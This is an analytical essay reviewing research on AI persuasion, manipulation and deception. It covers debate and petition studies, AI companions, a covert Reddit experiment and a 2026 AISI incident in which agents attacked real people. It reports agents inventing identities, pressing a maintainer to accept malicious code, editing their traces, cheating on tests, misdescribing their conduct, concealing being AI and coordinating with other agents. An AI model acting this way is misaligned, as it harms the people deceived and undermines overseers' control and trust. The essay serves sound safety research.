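The extra facts came with lower accuracy. One version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when told to concentrate on facts and 78% otherwise. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models may run out of reliable facts and fall back on weaker material. The false claims themselves don't seem to have helped persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

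One result in the 2025 study suggests that predicting listeners' reactions is useful. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to estimate how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind. Using it to choose the replies of openly available models, without any personal data, made them 2.3 points more persuasive and added about 1.15 claims per conversation. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points of persuasion, so the additional claims would explain only about 0.35 points of the gain. The rest may have come from anticipating how people react. But adding data about the individual helped little, so the model had probably learned which replies work on most people rather than how to read a particular person.

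Other research on tailoring is just as mixed, as *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports seven sub-studies in which ChatGPT wrote effective messages tailored to traits such as personality and moral outlook. However, *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 did as well as professional political campaigners overall but gained little from tailoring its messages to types of people.

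Tailoring can also go wrong. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other, and appeals that fitted the wrong person did worse than generic ones in both. Suppose that a message which fits its reader adds 2 points and one which misses costs 2. (These two numbers are invented.) The best standard model in AISI's guessing study was right about 57% of the time, and with that accuracy tailoring would gain an average of

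0.57 × 2 − 0.43 × 2 = 0.28 points.

At the specially trained model's 74%, the gain would be 0.96 points. We should therefore expect tailoring to bring small benefits when AI is mediocre at reading people, and those benefits could grow if AI improved.

An AI without personal data can still learn about its listener from what they type during a conversation. A message written in advance can't respond to the listener. In the 2025 study, a 200-word message of this kind moved people by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 10. A persuader that knew nothing about the person could therefore achieve roughly two-thirds of the effect. The remaining third might come from answering people's particular objections, which requires some understanding of what they think, or simply from giving them more facts over a longer time.

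### Actions and hidden aims

Opinions on a scale are easy to move, but the same methods may not get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this with 14,779 British adults in two experiments for AISI. The AI tried to get people to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, pig farming or child poverty, without revealing that this was its aim. To sign, people had to go to a separate page and enter their name and email address. The AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

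The second experiment compared eight strategies. Concentrating on facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan exactly when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI choose and combine strategies as it went raised it the most, by 23.7 points. That 2.5-point lead over planning is weak evidence that the AI gained from judging what each person needed. With about 1,000 people per strategy, the difference between two signing rates can have a standard error of up to about 2.2 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Combining strategies might also work without any judgement about the individual, because it gives everyone several reasons to act.

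Hackenburg and colleagues also found no correlation between how well a version of the AI changed opinions and how well it got signatures. But they compared only 15 versions in the first experiment and eight in the second. By my calculation, even the first result is consistent with a true correlation as high as about 0.5, so this doesn't show that the two abilities are unrelated. The difference in who responded was clearer, with opinions moving mostly among people who did not already support the cause and the extra signatures coming mostly from people who did. The AI could get a supporter to sign by asking her to do something she already thought worthwhile, without needing to find out what would change her mind.

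The petition conversations concealed the AI's purpose, but many participants favoured the causes. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave some AI agents aims that conflicted with the user's interests. They gave 233 people imaginary financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. One agent tried to help, another secretly promoted a harmful option, and a third did the same using psychological tactics such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

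In the financial problems, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either of the manipulative agents, compared with 28% or 36% with the helpful agent (the paper gives both figures). In the emotional problems, the rates were about 42% with either manipulative agent and 13% with the helpful one. Giving an agent tactics as well as a hidden aim therefore made no clear difference to people's choices. The tactics may have made the agent easier to catch, since 29% of its users in the financial problems mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% for the agent that had only the hidden aim. Each group had only about 40 people, so Sabour and colleagues could have missed a modest benefit from the tactics. The participants also had no real money at stake.

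A larger study found a similar effect on real choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose a book to keep. When a search engine promoted the sponsored books, 22.4% of people chose one, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. When an AI assistant promoted them, 61.2% did. When the researchers told the assistant to hide its intent, fewer than 10% of users detected the promotion. An assistant that decides which books to mention and how to describe them has a good deal of influence before it knows anything about the reader. The same would be true of a bank's assistant that decides which funds Maria hears about.

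### What mind-reading contributes

AI needs some theory of mind to hold a persuasive conversation. It has to understand an objection to answer it, and it has to notice when someone already agrees. But the experiments give little sign that AI's lead over human experts comes from understanding listeners better than they do. In MindGames, too, o3 persuaded people with messages that took little account of what they knew and wanted. I think most of AI's present advantage in changing opinions comes from the amount it can say, and only a small part from insight into the individual. It is less clear why AI has an advantage in getting people to act. In the donation study, listeners rated the AI above the canvassers on everything from emotional appeal to practical planning, but that may only mean that they had found it convincing.

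These experiments could understate what mind-reading can do. The AI that faced the debaters had instructions to argue from facts, so it may have made little use of whatever it understood about its listeners. The profiles in the tailoring studies also contained much less than Maria's bank could know about her. Personalisation added 0.43 points in 2025 with the models of that time and short profiles, so we can infer little from that result about what a later model could do with a long history.

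AI's victories over debaters and canvassers are therefore weak evidence that modelling people better brings more power over them. They are also a reason not to be reassured by AI's failures at mind-reading, since a system that models people poorly can still beat a world-class debater by producing plenty of material.

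## Lasting and widespread influence outside the laboratory

AI was more persuasive than debaters and canvassers in single conversations with paid study participants, but most of its effect on their opinions wore off within months. The fourth premise of the worry about manipulation is that copies of one system can address very many people at once, and many of those people may talk to the system for years. Influence could therefore deepen in one person over time and spread across a population. There is much less evidence about either possibility than about single conversations.

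### Four weeks with an AI companion

Researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford looked for changes in about 2,000 British adults who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). Each participant used one of five versions of the same Meta model. The researchers had trained an adjustment to the model's internal activity that made it seek a relationship, for example by showing emotion and talking about itself. Adding the adjustment made the model behave like a companion, and subtracting it made the model behave like a tool. Half the participants discussed personal matters and half discussed British policies. For half the participants, the model kept notes on earlier conversations.

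In the first session, people rated the companion-like versions 11 points more engaging than the tool-like ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points. But participants grew more attached over time. Their sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week, and somewhat faster with the companion-like versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists also see in addiction. However, most of the rise came in the last week, so it may partly be a reaction to losing access soon. The companion-like versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional health or loneliness.

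When the study ended, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of a goodbye were about twice those in a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once, which implies that about 28% of that group said goodbye. Because a goodbye takes time, it is a better sign of attachment than a rating. But the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, and people may say goodbye just to be polite, which seems more called for after twenty conversations than after one. The companion-like versions did not get significantly more goodbyes on average than the tool-like ones.

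Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. But 28% would show this pattern by coincidence if the two changes were unrelated, because wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41% (0.68 × 0.41 = 0.28). The randomised comparison is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a companion-like version instead of a tool-like one, one extra person showed the pattern.

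People can be sad to lose an AI and still ignore its advice, so their attachment doesn't show how much it influences them. The study's closest measure of influence is reliance, which covers acting on the AI's advice, using its information and wanting to talk problems over with it. The companion-like versions raised reliance by less than 3 points. Discussing personal matters instead of politics raised it by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth. But nobody tested whether the AI could use this reliance to get people to act against their interests. A direct test would compare an AI's influence on people who have never used it with its influence on people who have talked to it every day for a month.

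Repeated use did shift one belief. People who had spent the month with a companion-like version were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious, while a single conversation made no detectable difference a month later. Nobody had argued for this view, although the companion-like versions talked as if they had feelings. This is a small example of the accidental influence that Altman described.

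Participants easily noticed when the AI remembered them, but its memory had no effect on how much they enjoyed the conversations and little effect on how attached they became. Even without a memory, the companion-like versions seemed much more personalised to them than the tool-like ones, so a warm manner was apparently enough to make people feel that the AI knew them.

That warmth also made the model a worse adviser. In separate tests, its score for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, rose from 37% at the most tool-like setting to 89% at the most companion-like. Both settings were somewhat more extreme than the ones participants used. If the bank's assistant became warmer, Maria might grow fonder of it while its advice became less reliable.

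### The covert Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their view.

From November 2024 to March 2025, AI-run accounts replied to 1,061 posts. According to the team's own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), models wrote 16 drafts of each reply, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner for harmful content. One group of replies took account of the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. After the team excluded posts that users later deleted, 478 remained.

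| Who wrote the reply | Share that earned a delta | Percentile among all regular commenters | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with the poster's guessed traits | 18.0% | 99th | 98th |
| AI that saw only the post | 16.8% | 98th | 96th |
| AI trained on past replies that earned deltas | 9.0% | 88th | 75th |
| Human users | 2.7% | | |

The comparison with the average human reply favors the AI, because the human average includes hasty replies, whereas the AI posted the best of 16 drafts. The percentiles are more informative because they compare the AI with people who had replied at least 30 times in the past year, and the experts among them had also earned at least 30 deltas before that. Still, more than half of the original posts are missing from the results, and nobody knows how the AI did with the people who deleted them.

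Knowing the poster's traits seems to have added little here too. With about 160 posts in each group, the 1.2-point difference is consistent with anything from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 10.

The AI's accounts also posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Readers can't check a stranger's life story, so they may have awarded some of the deltas for an invented biography rather than a better argument. A human willing to lie could have done the same. iAfrica reports that the researchers also falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent.

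None of the users had consented, and the forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written posts. The moderators learned of the study only when the researchers told them in March 2025. They complained to the university and asked it to block publication, discipline the researchers and apologise, according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*. The researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules, and that their work could help online communities protect users from malicious AI.

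The university's ethics committee had warned the researchers that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes, but its advice was not binding. 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands, and that the researchers decided not to publish. Outsiders can therefore judge the results only from a short summary. The researchers' defence seems weak to me, since they deceived the people they said they wanted to protect.

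According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same question without deceiving anyone, by using a downloaded copy of the forum. Linch notes that in OpenAI's study, contractors who rated arguments by GPT-4o placed it at about the 78th percentile of human writers, compared with the 98th for the Zurich accounts, and suggests that laboratory tests may understate what a model can do. The two percentiles measure different things, since the first comes from raters and the second from people who said their own minds had changed. Linch argues more convincingly that real manipulators will lie too, so an unethical experiment may be closer to what they can achieve than an ethical one.

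### Fraud, recruitment and influence operations

People already use AI for these purposes. AISI lists reports from the past year that state-linked groups used AI to build false identities to get hired as IT workers in Western companies, that extremist groups used it to scale up recruitment, and that influence operations used it to produce material quickly in many languages. AISI cautions that such examples do not show how effective the influence was.

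The available evidence suggests that many influence operations fail. In 2024, OpenAI published its first report on covert operations that had used its models, and Tadepalli points out that none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. More recently, the Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind, but this is only an impression.

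These cases probably make AI look weaker than it is, because operations that fool everyone do not appear in reports. A failed propaganda campaign also reveals little about fraud, because a propagandist has to persuade many people, while someone with a false identity needs only one company to hire them.

### Why so little seems to have changed

Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, we should be able to see its effects, and that we can't. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the November 2026 midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. A few campaigns used chatbots to text voters. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged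 for an hour or more.

The advertisements are weak evidence about AI's persuasive ability because experiments have found AI to be most persuasive in conversation, and an advertisement made with AI is not a conversation. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, and they would already include any voters whom the advertisements had won over before the pollsters called. The text messages more closely resemble the experiments, but their main problem was that hardly anyone answered.

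Tadepalli thinks experiments make persuasion too easy because participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trustworthy source. Simon agrees that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate that persuading a voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. AI makes writing the messages almost free, but by this estimate it reduces a campaign's total cost by only a quarter to a half.

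Linch reaches a similar view of the present by ranking AI on a rough scale of human ability:

- the median person
- the median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making sales
- the best humans
- superhuman.

In October 2026, Linch placed AI between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. In December, Linch kept that estimate for the real world but placed AI in laboratory settings between professionals and the best humans. The real-world estimate covers long relationships and building political movements as well as short conversations. Linch bases it partly on how little the world seems to have changed, and partly on the fact that people in jobs that depend on persuasion use AI no more than other white-collar workers do. If AI were as good at persuasion as at programming, they might have adopted it as eagerly as software engineers have.

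There are three replies to this reasoning:

- **Weak elicitation:** users may not be getting the best out of the models. A campaign that asks a standard chatbot for slogans learns little about what a system could do if someone had trained it to persuade.
- **Slow adoption:** organisations may take years to adopt even a very good persuader. A programmer can see at once whether AI's code runs, but a campaign manager can't easily tell whether a message changed any votes. Low use is therefore weaker evidence of low ability in politics than it would be in programming.
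- **Hidden effects:** some effects would be real but too small to see. Suppose that everyone who answered the campaign's texts responded as people did in AISI's second petition experiment, in which AI got about 19 more people in every 100 to sign. The campaign would then have moved 0.017 × 0.19 = 0.3% of the voters it targeted. Nobody could detect that when polls miss by four points.

The last reply explains why persuasion could be hard to see, but if it is correct, so is most of Tadepalli's point, because an influence of 0.3% would decide only very close elections.

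A better objection is that some systems don't have to compete for attention. Bots on social media have to interrupt strangers, but Maria opens her bank's assistant herself and wants its answer. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, an assistant in that position got 61% of people to choose a sponsored book. A third of the people in Kirk and colleagues' study had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. Tadepalli sets aside a related case, an AI that controls what a platform recommends. The evidence from elections and fake accounts therefore gives good reason to doubt that bots are swaying strangers on a large scale, but it is much less reassuring about assistants that people already rely on.

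### Reach and skill

A simple calculation shows how attention and persuasive skill combine. Suppose a campaign offers a million people a conversation with an AI and 1% accept. If 19 in every 100 of those then sign a petition that they would not otherwise have signed, the number of extra signatures is

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.19 = 1,900.

That takes 10,000 conversations, about as many as a typical professional canvasser in the last section had held in their career. Copies of an AI could hold all 10,000 in a day.

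Doubling the share of people who accept has the same effect as doubling the share who are persuaded, but the share who accept has far more room to grow. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 21% of people in the petition experiment signed without persuasion. Even a perfect persuader could therefore add only 79 signatures per 100 people, about four times the present effect. The share who accept could in principle rise a hundredfold, from 1% to 100%.

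| Share who accept | 19 in 100 moved | 38 in 100 moved | 79 in 100 moved (the maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 190 | 380 | 790 |
| 1% | 1,900 | 3,800 | 7,900 |
| 10% | 19,000 | 38,000 | 79,000 |
| 50% | 95,000 | 190,000 | 395,000 |

An AI with today's skill and a 10% acceptance rate would get more signatures than a perfect persuader with a 1% acceptance rate. The choice of strategy matters even less at present. At 1% acceptance, the worst of the eight strategies in the petition experiment would produce 1,620 extra signatures and the best 2,370. Raising acceptance from 1% to 1.5% would add slightly more signatures than switching from the worst strategy to the best. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main bottleneck may be getting people to engage at all.

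All these figures depend on the laboratory effect carrying over to unpaid people, and it might not, because they can leave whenever they like. With the texting campaign's 1.7% reply rate, a million messages would bring 17,000 replies and, at the laboratory rate, 3,230 extra signatures. If only the people who stayed for an hour counted, there would be between 323 and 646. This is a harsh standard, since the conversations in the petition experiments lasted about seven minutes. On the other hand, people who accept a conversation probably sympathise with the cause already, and sympathisers were the people AI most often got to sign. But signing a petition takes little effort, so the effect on a vote or on someone's savings could be much smaller.

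Reach matters less when the persuader needs to persuade only one particular person, such as the gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's game. Skill can also increase reach, because an AI that understood people better might write a first message that more people would answer. Experiments that pay people to have the conversation can't measure this effect.

### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Nobody can persuade more than 100 people in 100, but that doesn't tell us how close to the limit an AI could get.

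Binder argues that what AI could achieve by honest means alone sets a minimum for how persuasive it could be, which is a reason to expect that it could surpass the best human persuaders. Binder compares an AI that persuades honestly to a market maker, a trader who earns a margin on deals that benefit both sides. The argument does not cover the harmful cases. If a fund would leave Maria worse off, the assistant can't persuade her by truthfully showing that she would gain. But it could find a deal that helps her slightly and keep most of the benefit for the bank.

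Particular tactics seem to have limits. In Kirk and colleagues' study, people liked the moderately companion-like version best and became most attached to it, while the most companion-like one put some of them off. In the contests with debaters, each doubling of the number of factual claims was associated with about the same gain in persuasion. An AI that already makes 37 claims would need 37 more for its next such gain, and at some point people would stop reading. An AI that could tell when one tactic was losing its effect might have more influence by switching to another.

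An AI could also influence a person more than a single conversation allows, because it need not work on them directly. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* points out that an AI could influence someone's allies and nearly all the information that person sees. Even if no argument from the assistant could get Maria to buy the expensive fund, neighbours who had consulted it might sincerely recommend the fund to her. An experiment that gives each participant a separate conversation would not detect this effect.

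## Whether AI deceives more as it becomes more capable

The argument's last premise is that some systems, or the people who direct them, will use their influence against the people they talk to. A system that can deceive people won't necessarily do it. Capability is what a system can do if it tries or if someone asks it to, and propensity is how often it does so unprompted. The bank's assistant might be able to mislead Maria about fees and never do it, or it might try often and fail.

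The number of people an assistant deceives depends on both:

people deceived = conversations × chance that it tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

Suppose an old assistant tries to deceive people in 10% of conversations and succeeds in 5% of its attempts. It deceives people in 5 of every 1,000 conversations (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05). Its replacement tries in only 1% of conversations but succeeds 80% of the time, so it deceives people in 8 (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.80). These numbers are invented, but a developer could similarly make a model much less inclined to deceive and still leave its users worse off.

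### The ability to deceive

Language models acquired the basic ability to deceive some years ago. Hagendorff (2024), in *Deception abilities emerged in large language models*, tested models on short written problems. In one, a burglar asks which of two rooms holds an expensive object, and the model has to choose which room to name. Older models failed such tasks, while GPT-4 named the wrong room almost every time. When the burglar expected a lie, GPT-4 gave the deceptive answer only about 71% of the time, even with instructions to reason step by step. Hagendorff asked the model to protect the object, so the results measure GPT-4's ability to deceive rather than its inclination to do so.

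The poker study *Readable Minds* tested whether a deceiver needs a model of its victim. Three copies of Anthropic's Claude played 100 hands in each of 20 sessions. In half the sessions they could keep notes from one hand to the next, and in half they had advice on poker strategy. A simple bluff meant raising the bet with weak cards, whoever the opponent was. Model-based deception meant raising because Claude expected that particular opponent to fold. The table shows the share of hands that contained each.

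| What the agents had | Simple bluffs | Model-based deception |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and strategy advice | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Memory only | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| Strategy advice only | 14.0% | 0% |
| Neither | 19.8% | 0% |

In one case, an agent noted that an opponent called Doyle tended to fold when someone bet aggressively late in a hand. It later raised three times with poor cards until Doyle folded.

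The simple bluffs show that an agent can deceive someone without a model of them. It does need a model to tailor a deception to one person, and the agents could only do this when they had a record of how that opponent had behaved. The zeros for agents without a record are therefore not very surprising. The records that agents did have weren't very accurate. Of 56 descriptions that agents wrote of their opponents, 55% were right about the direction in which the opponent differed from the other players, which is no better than guessing. However, the more emphatic descriptions tended to be of players who stood out more. The results don't make clear whether the tailored bluffs won more chips than the simple ones.

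Bluffing is also part of poker, so an agent that bluffs isn't breaking any rule or betraying anyone's trust. Learning how prone models are to deceive requires looking at what they do when nobody has asked them to deceive.

### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI agents (models that work through long tasks by themselves) could solve cyber-security challenges on simulated networks. It ran the test 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

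In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several human identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also contacted people directly and tried to persuade them to run malicious code.

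The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But it warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented the attempt from succeeding. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. It did so because that might help it finish its task. The invented identities could only help by making the maintainer believe that other people supported the code, so this was attempted deception by the definition used here, regardless of what the model believed.

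The unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), and none of the 44 runs with the other five models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). But the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

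The test conditions also made such behaviour more likely than it would be in ordinary use. AISI had given the agents internet access, switched off some of the developers' safety filters, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. That mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

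Like Mythos 5, OpenAI agents have used a false identity. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how they took over an old German-language wiki to use as a message board and impersonated its administrator, for reasons nobody knows.

### What the agent took to be real

During the incident, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI by recreating the situation in a simulator with no internet access. They restarted the agent from a summary of its earlier work, with up to 16 added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the agent carry on or asked it about the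 situation.

With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was against the rules. But when left to carry on with the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements. (Only preparing an attack also counted as continuing.) When the summary also explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%.

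Five of the six other models in this comparison also often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that continuing would harm someone. The sixth, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never continued. The number of models that acted against their own answers depended partly on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models clearly did so.

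Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. In about 90% of its answers about this, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes used the circular argument that a fair test must have a solution, so the person standing in the way must be part of the test.

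Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached whatever conclusion allowed it to continue. They argue that lack of ability doesn't explain the bad reasons, because Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable models did. They also observe that all the clearly bad reasons they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. This second observation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real, and people are less likely to notice a bad argument for a conclusion they know to be true.

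Another possibility is that training taught the model to give good answers to questions about harm but carried over poorly to long, difficult tasks. The two explanations could both be true. Either way, if the bank asked its assistant whether it would be wrong to mislead Maria, the answer would reveal little about what the assistant does when it has a sales target to meet.

Järviniemi and colleagues then looked for similar behaviour in 100 simulated challenges, with 200 to 500 runs for each model. The table shows how often each model went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

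| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Deception rates rise with each more capable OpenAI model. Anthropic's rates rise from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, then fall almost to zero in later models. Neither pattern cleanly measures the models' willingness to deceive. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short, they mostly cited practical obstacles, so they might have gone further had they been more capable. Opus 4.8 also ran out of space for its work in 153 of its 200 runs. It invented a false identity in 27% of runs, which is a better measure of its willingness to deceive than the 8% in the table.

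The low rates for Anthropic's later models may be too low. These models suspected that their behavior was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, and they might behave worse when they don't suspect a test. The rate for GPT-6 Astra may instead be too high. In 89% of its runs it concluded that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and it might have been more careful if it had taken them to be real.

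### Concealing that it is an AI

A much more ordinary kind of deception is letting someone believe that they are talking to a human. *RealityTest* (2026), another AISI study, measures how often models admit to being AI. About 750 people in 49 countries wrote or spoke, in one of five languages, the questions they would ask if they were unsure whether they were talking to a human. Each model then played a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, a companion or a financial scammer, with no instructions on whether to reveal that it was an AI. The main results cover only direct questions, such as "Are you a bot?"

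The share of answers that clearly disclosed that the model was an AI ranged from 8% to 92% among 17 text models, and from 10% to 57% among six speech models. The remaining answers included evasions as well as claims to be human, so not all of them were lies.

More capable models were not consistently more or less open. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed 13% of the time, and its much newer GPT-5.1 did so 86% of the time. But Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 disclosed 92% of the time, compared with 66% for the larger Opus 4.6. Differences in training may explain these results better than differences in ability. The wording of the question accounted for 26% of the variation in the text results, and the choice of model for 18%. Models were less open in roles that involved deceiving the user, such as running a scam.

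Instructions had the largest effect. The researchers took the three models of each kind that disclosed most often and added one sentence telling them never to say they were AI. Disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Opus 4.6 had disclosed almost 90% of the time with no role to play, but did so less than 5% of the time with the added sentence.

This is good evidence for the part of the premise about people who direct AI systems. A company that wants its assistant to pass as human can tell the model to do so, even if the model has no inclination to deceive. A rule that models must answer truthfully when asked if they are AI would help only some of the time. In the situations the study described, 31% of the questions asked directly whether the other party was an AI. Others asked about personal experiences or set a task, and many people didn't try to find out at all. Someone who thinks they have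 met a possible partner online, for example, may not want to risk giving offence by asking.

### Cheating and capability

If the propensity to deceive rose steadily with capability, the strongest models should cheat the most. AISI measured cheating in cyber-security tasks, counting any shortcut that the rules banned or that went outside the task's scope. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results for five models, each tested in 475 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

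These results show no clear trend in either direction. With that many runs, the differences among the three successive OpenAI models and between the two Anthropic models could easily be due to chance. But five models are too few to rule out a gradual trend.

However, a model that cheats by looking up an answer it was supposed to work out deceives someone only if it leads them to think it followed the rules. When AISI later asked the models about what they had done, they described their behavior as wrong less than half the time. Some of the other answers may have been lies, but a model could also have misunderstood the rules, and telling the two apart would require a way to detect when a model is lying.

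A low score on cheating also doesn't rule out serious deception elsewhere. Mythos Preview cheated least of the five models, but Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of its runs in AISI's simulated challenges. These results involve different models, tasks and definitions of misconduct, so they don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to assume that a model is equally prone to deception in every setting.

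Some evidence also suggests that incidents as serious as the one at AISI are rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. The search, which didn't cover AISI's test, found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems, and no others of similar or greater severity. In all four, the instructions falsely stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access.

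Dividing four by 481 million would not give a rate of deception, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach anyone outside. Claude also reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, so a lie to a user in an ordinary conversation could have gone unnoticed.

### The ape-language objection

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI scheming is repeating the mistakes of early research on ape language. An AI system schemes when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that people don't want it to have. The paper came from AISI itself, a year before the incident.

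In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers thought they were teaching apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Sarah, the chimpanzee in Premack and Woodruff's banana experiment, communicated with tokens. Researchers who had raised the animals and stood to become famous noted the most impressive moments without asking how often such combinations of signs would occur by chance. Then Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated requests for an orange.

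Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in studies of scheming, including reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and language that attributes human motives to models. In one well-known experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then gave it a chance to disable an oversight mechanism. A model that did so may have been following the instruction, much as Nim responded to his trainers' cues. They don't rule out that AI might scheme, and they want better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

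This objection least affects the finding that models conceal what they are, because a reader can check whether a model disclosed that it was AI without deciding what the model wanted. The study also compared the same models with and without an instruction to hide the truth, across many conversations. The objection doesn't undermine Hagendorff's result either, as long as that result is taken to be about capability.

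The poker study had proper control conditions, but AI models judged how sophisticated the agents' understanding of their opponents was. The main judge was a version of Claude, as were the players, although GPT-4o gave the same rating about 80% of the time. We can safely conclude that agents with notes used them to decide when to bluff, but claims about how deeply they understood their opponents are less certain.

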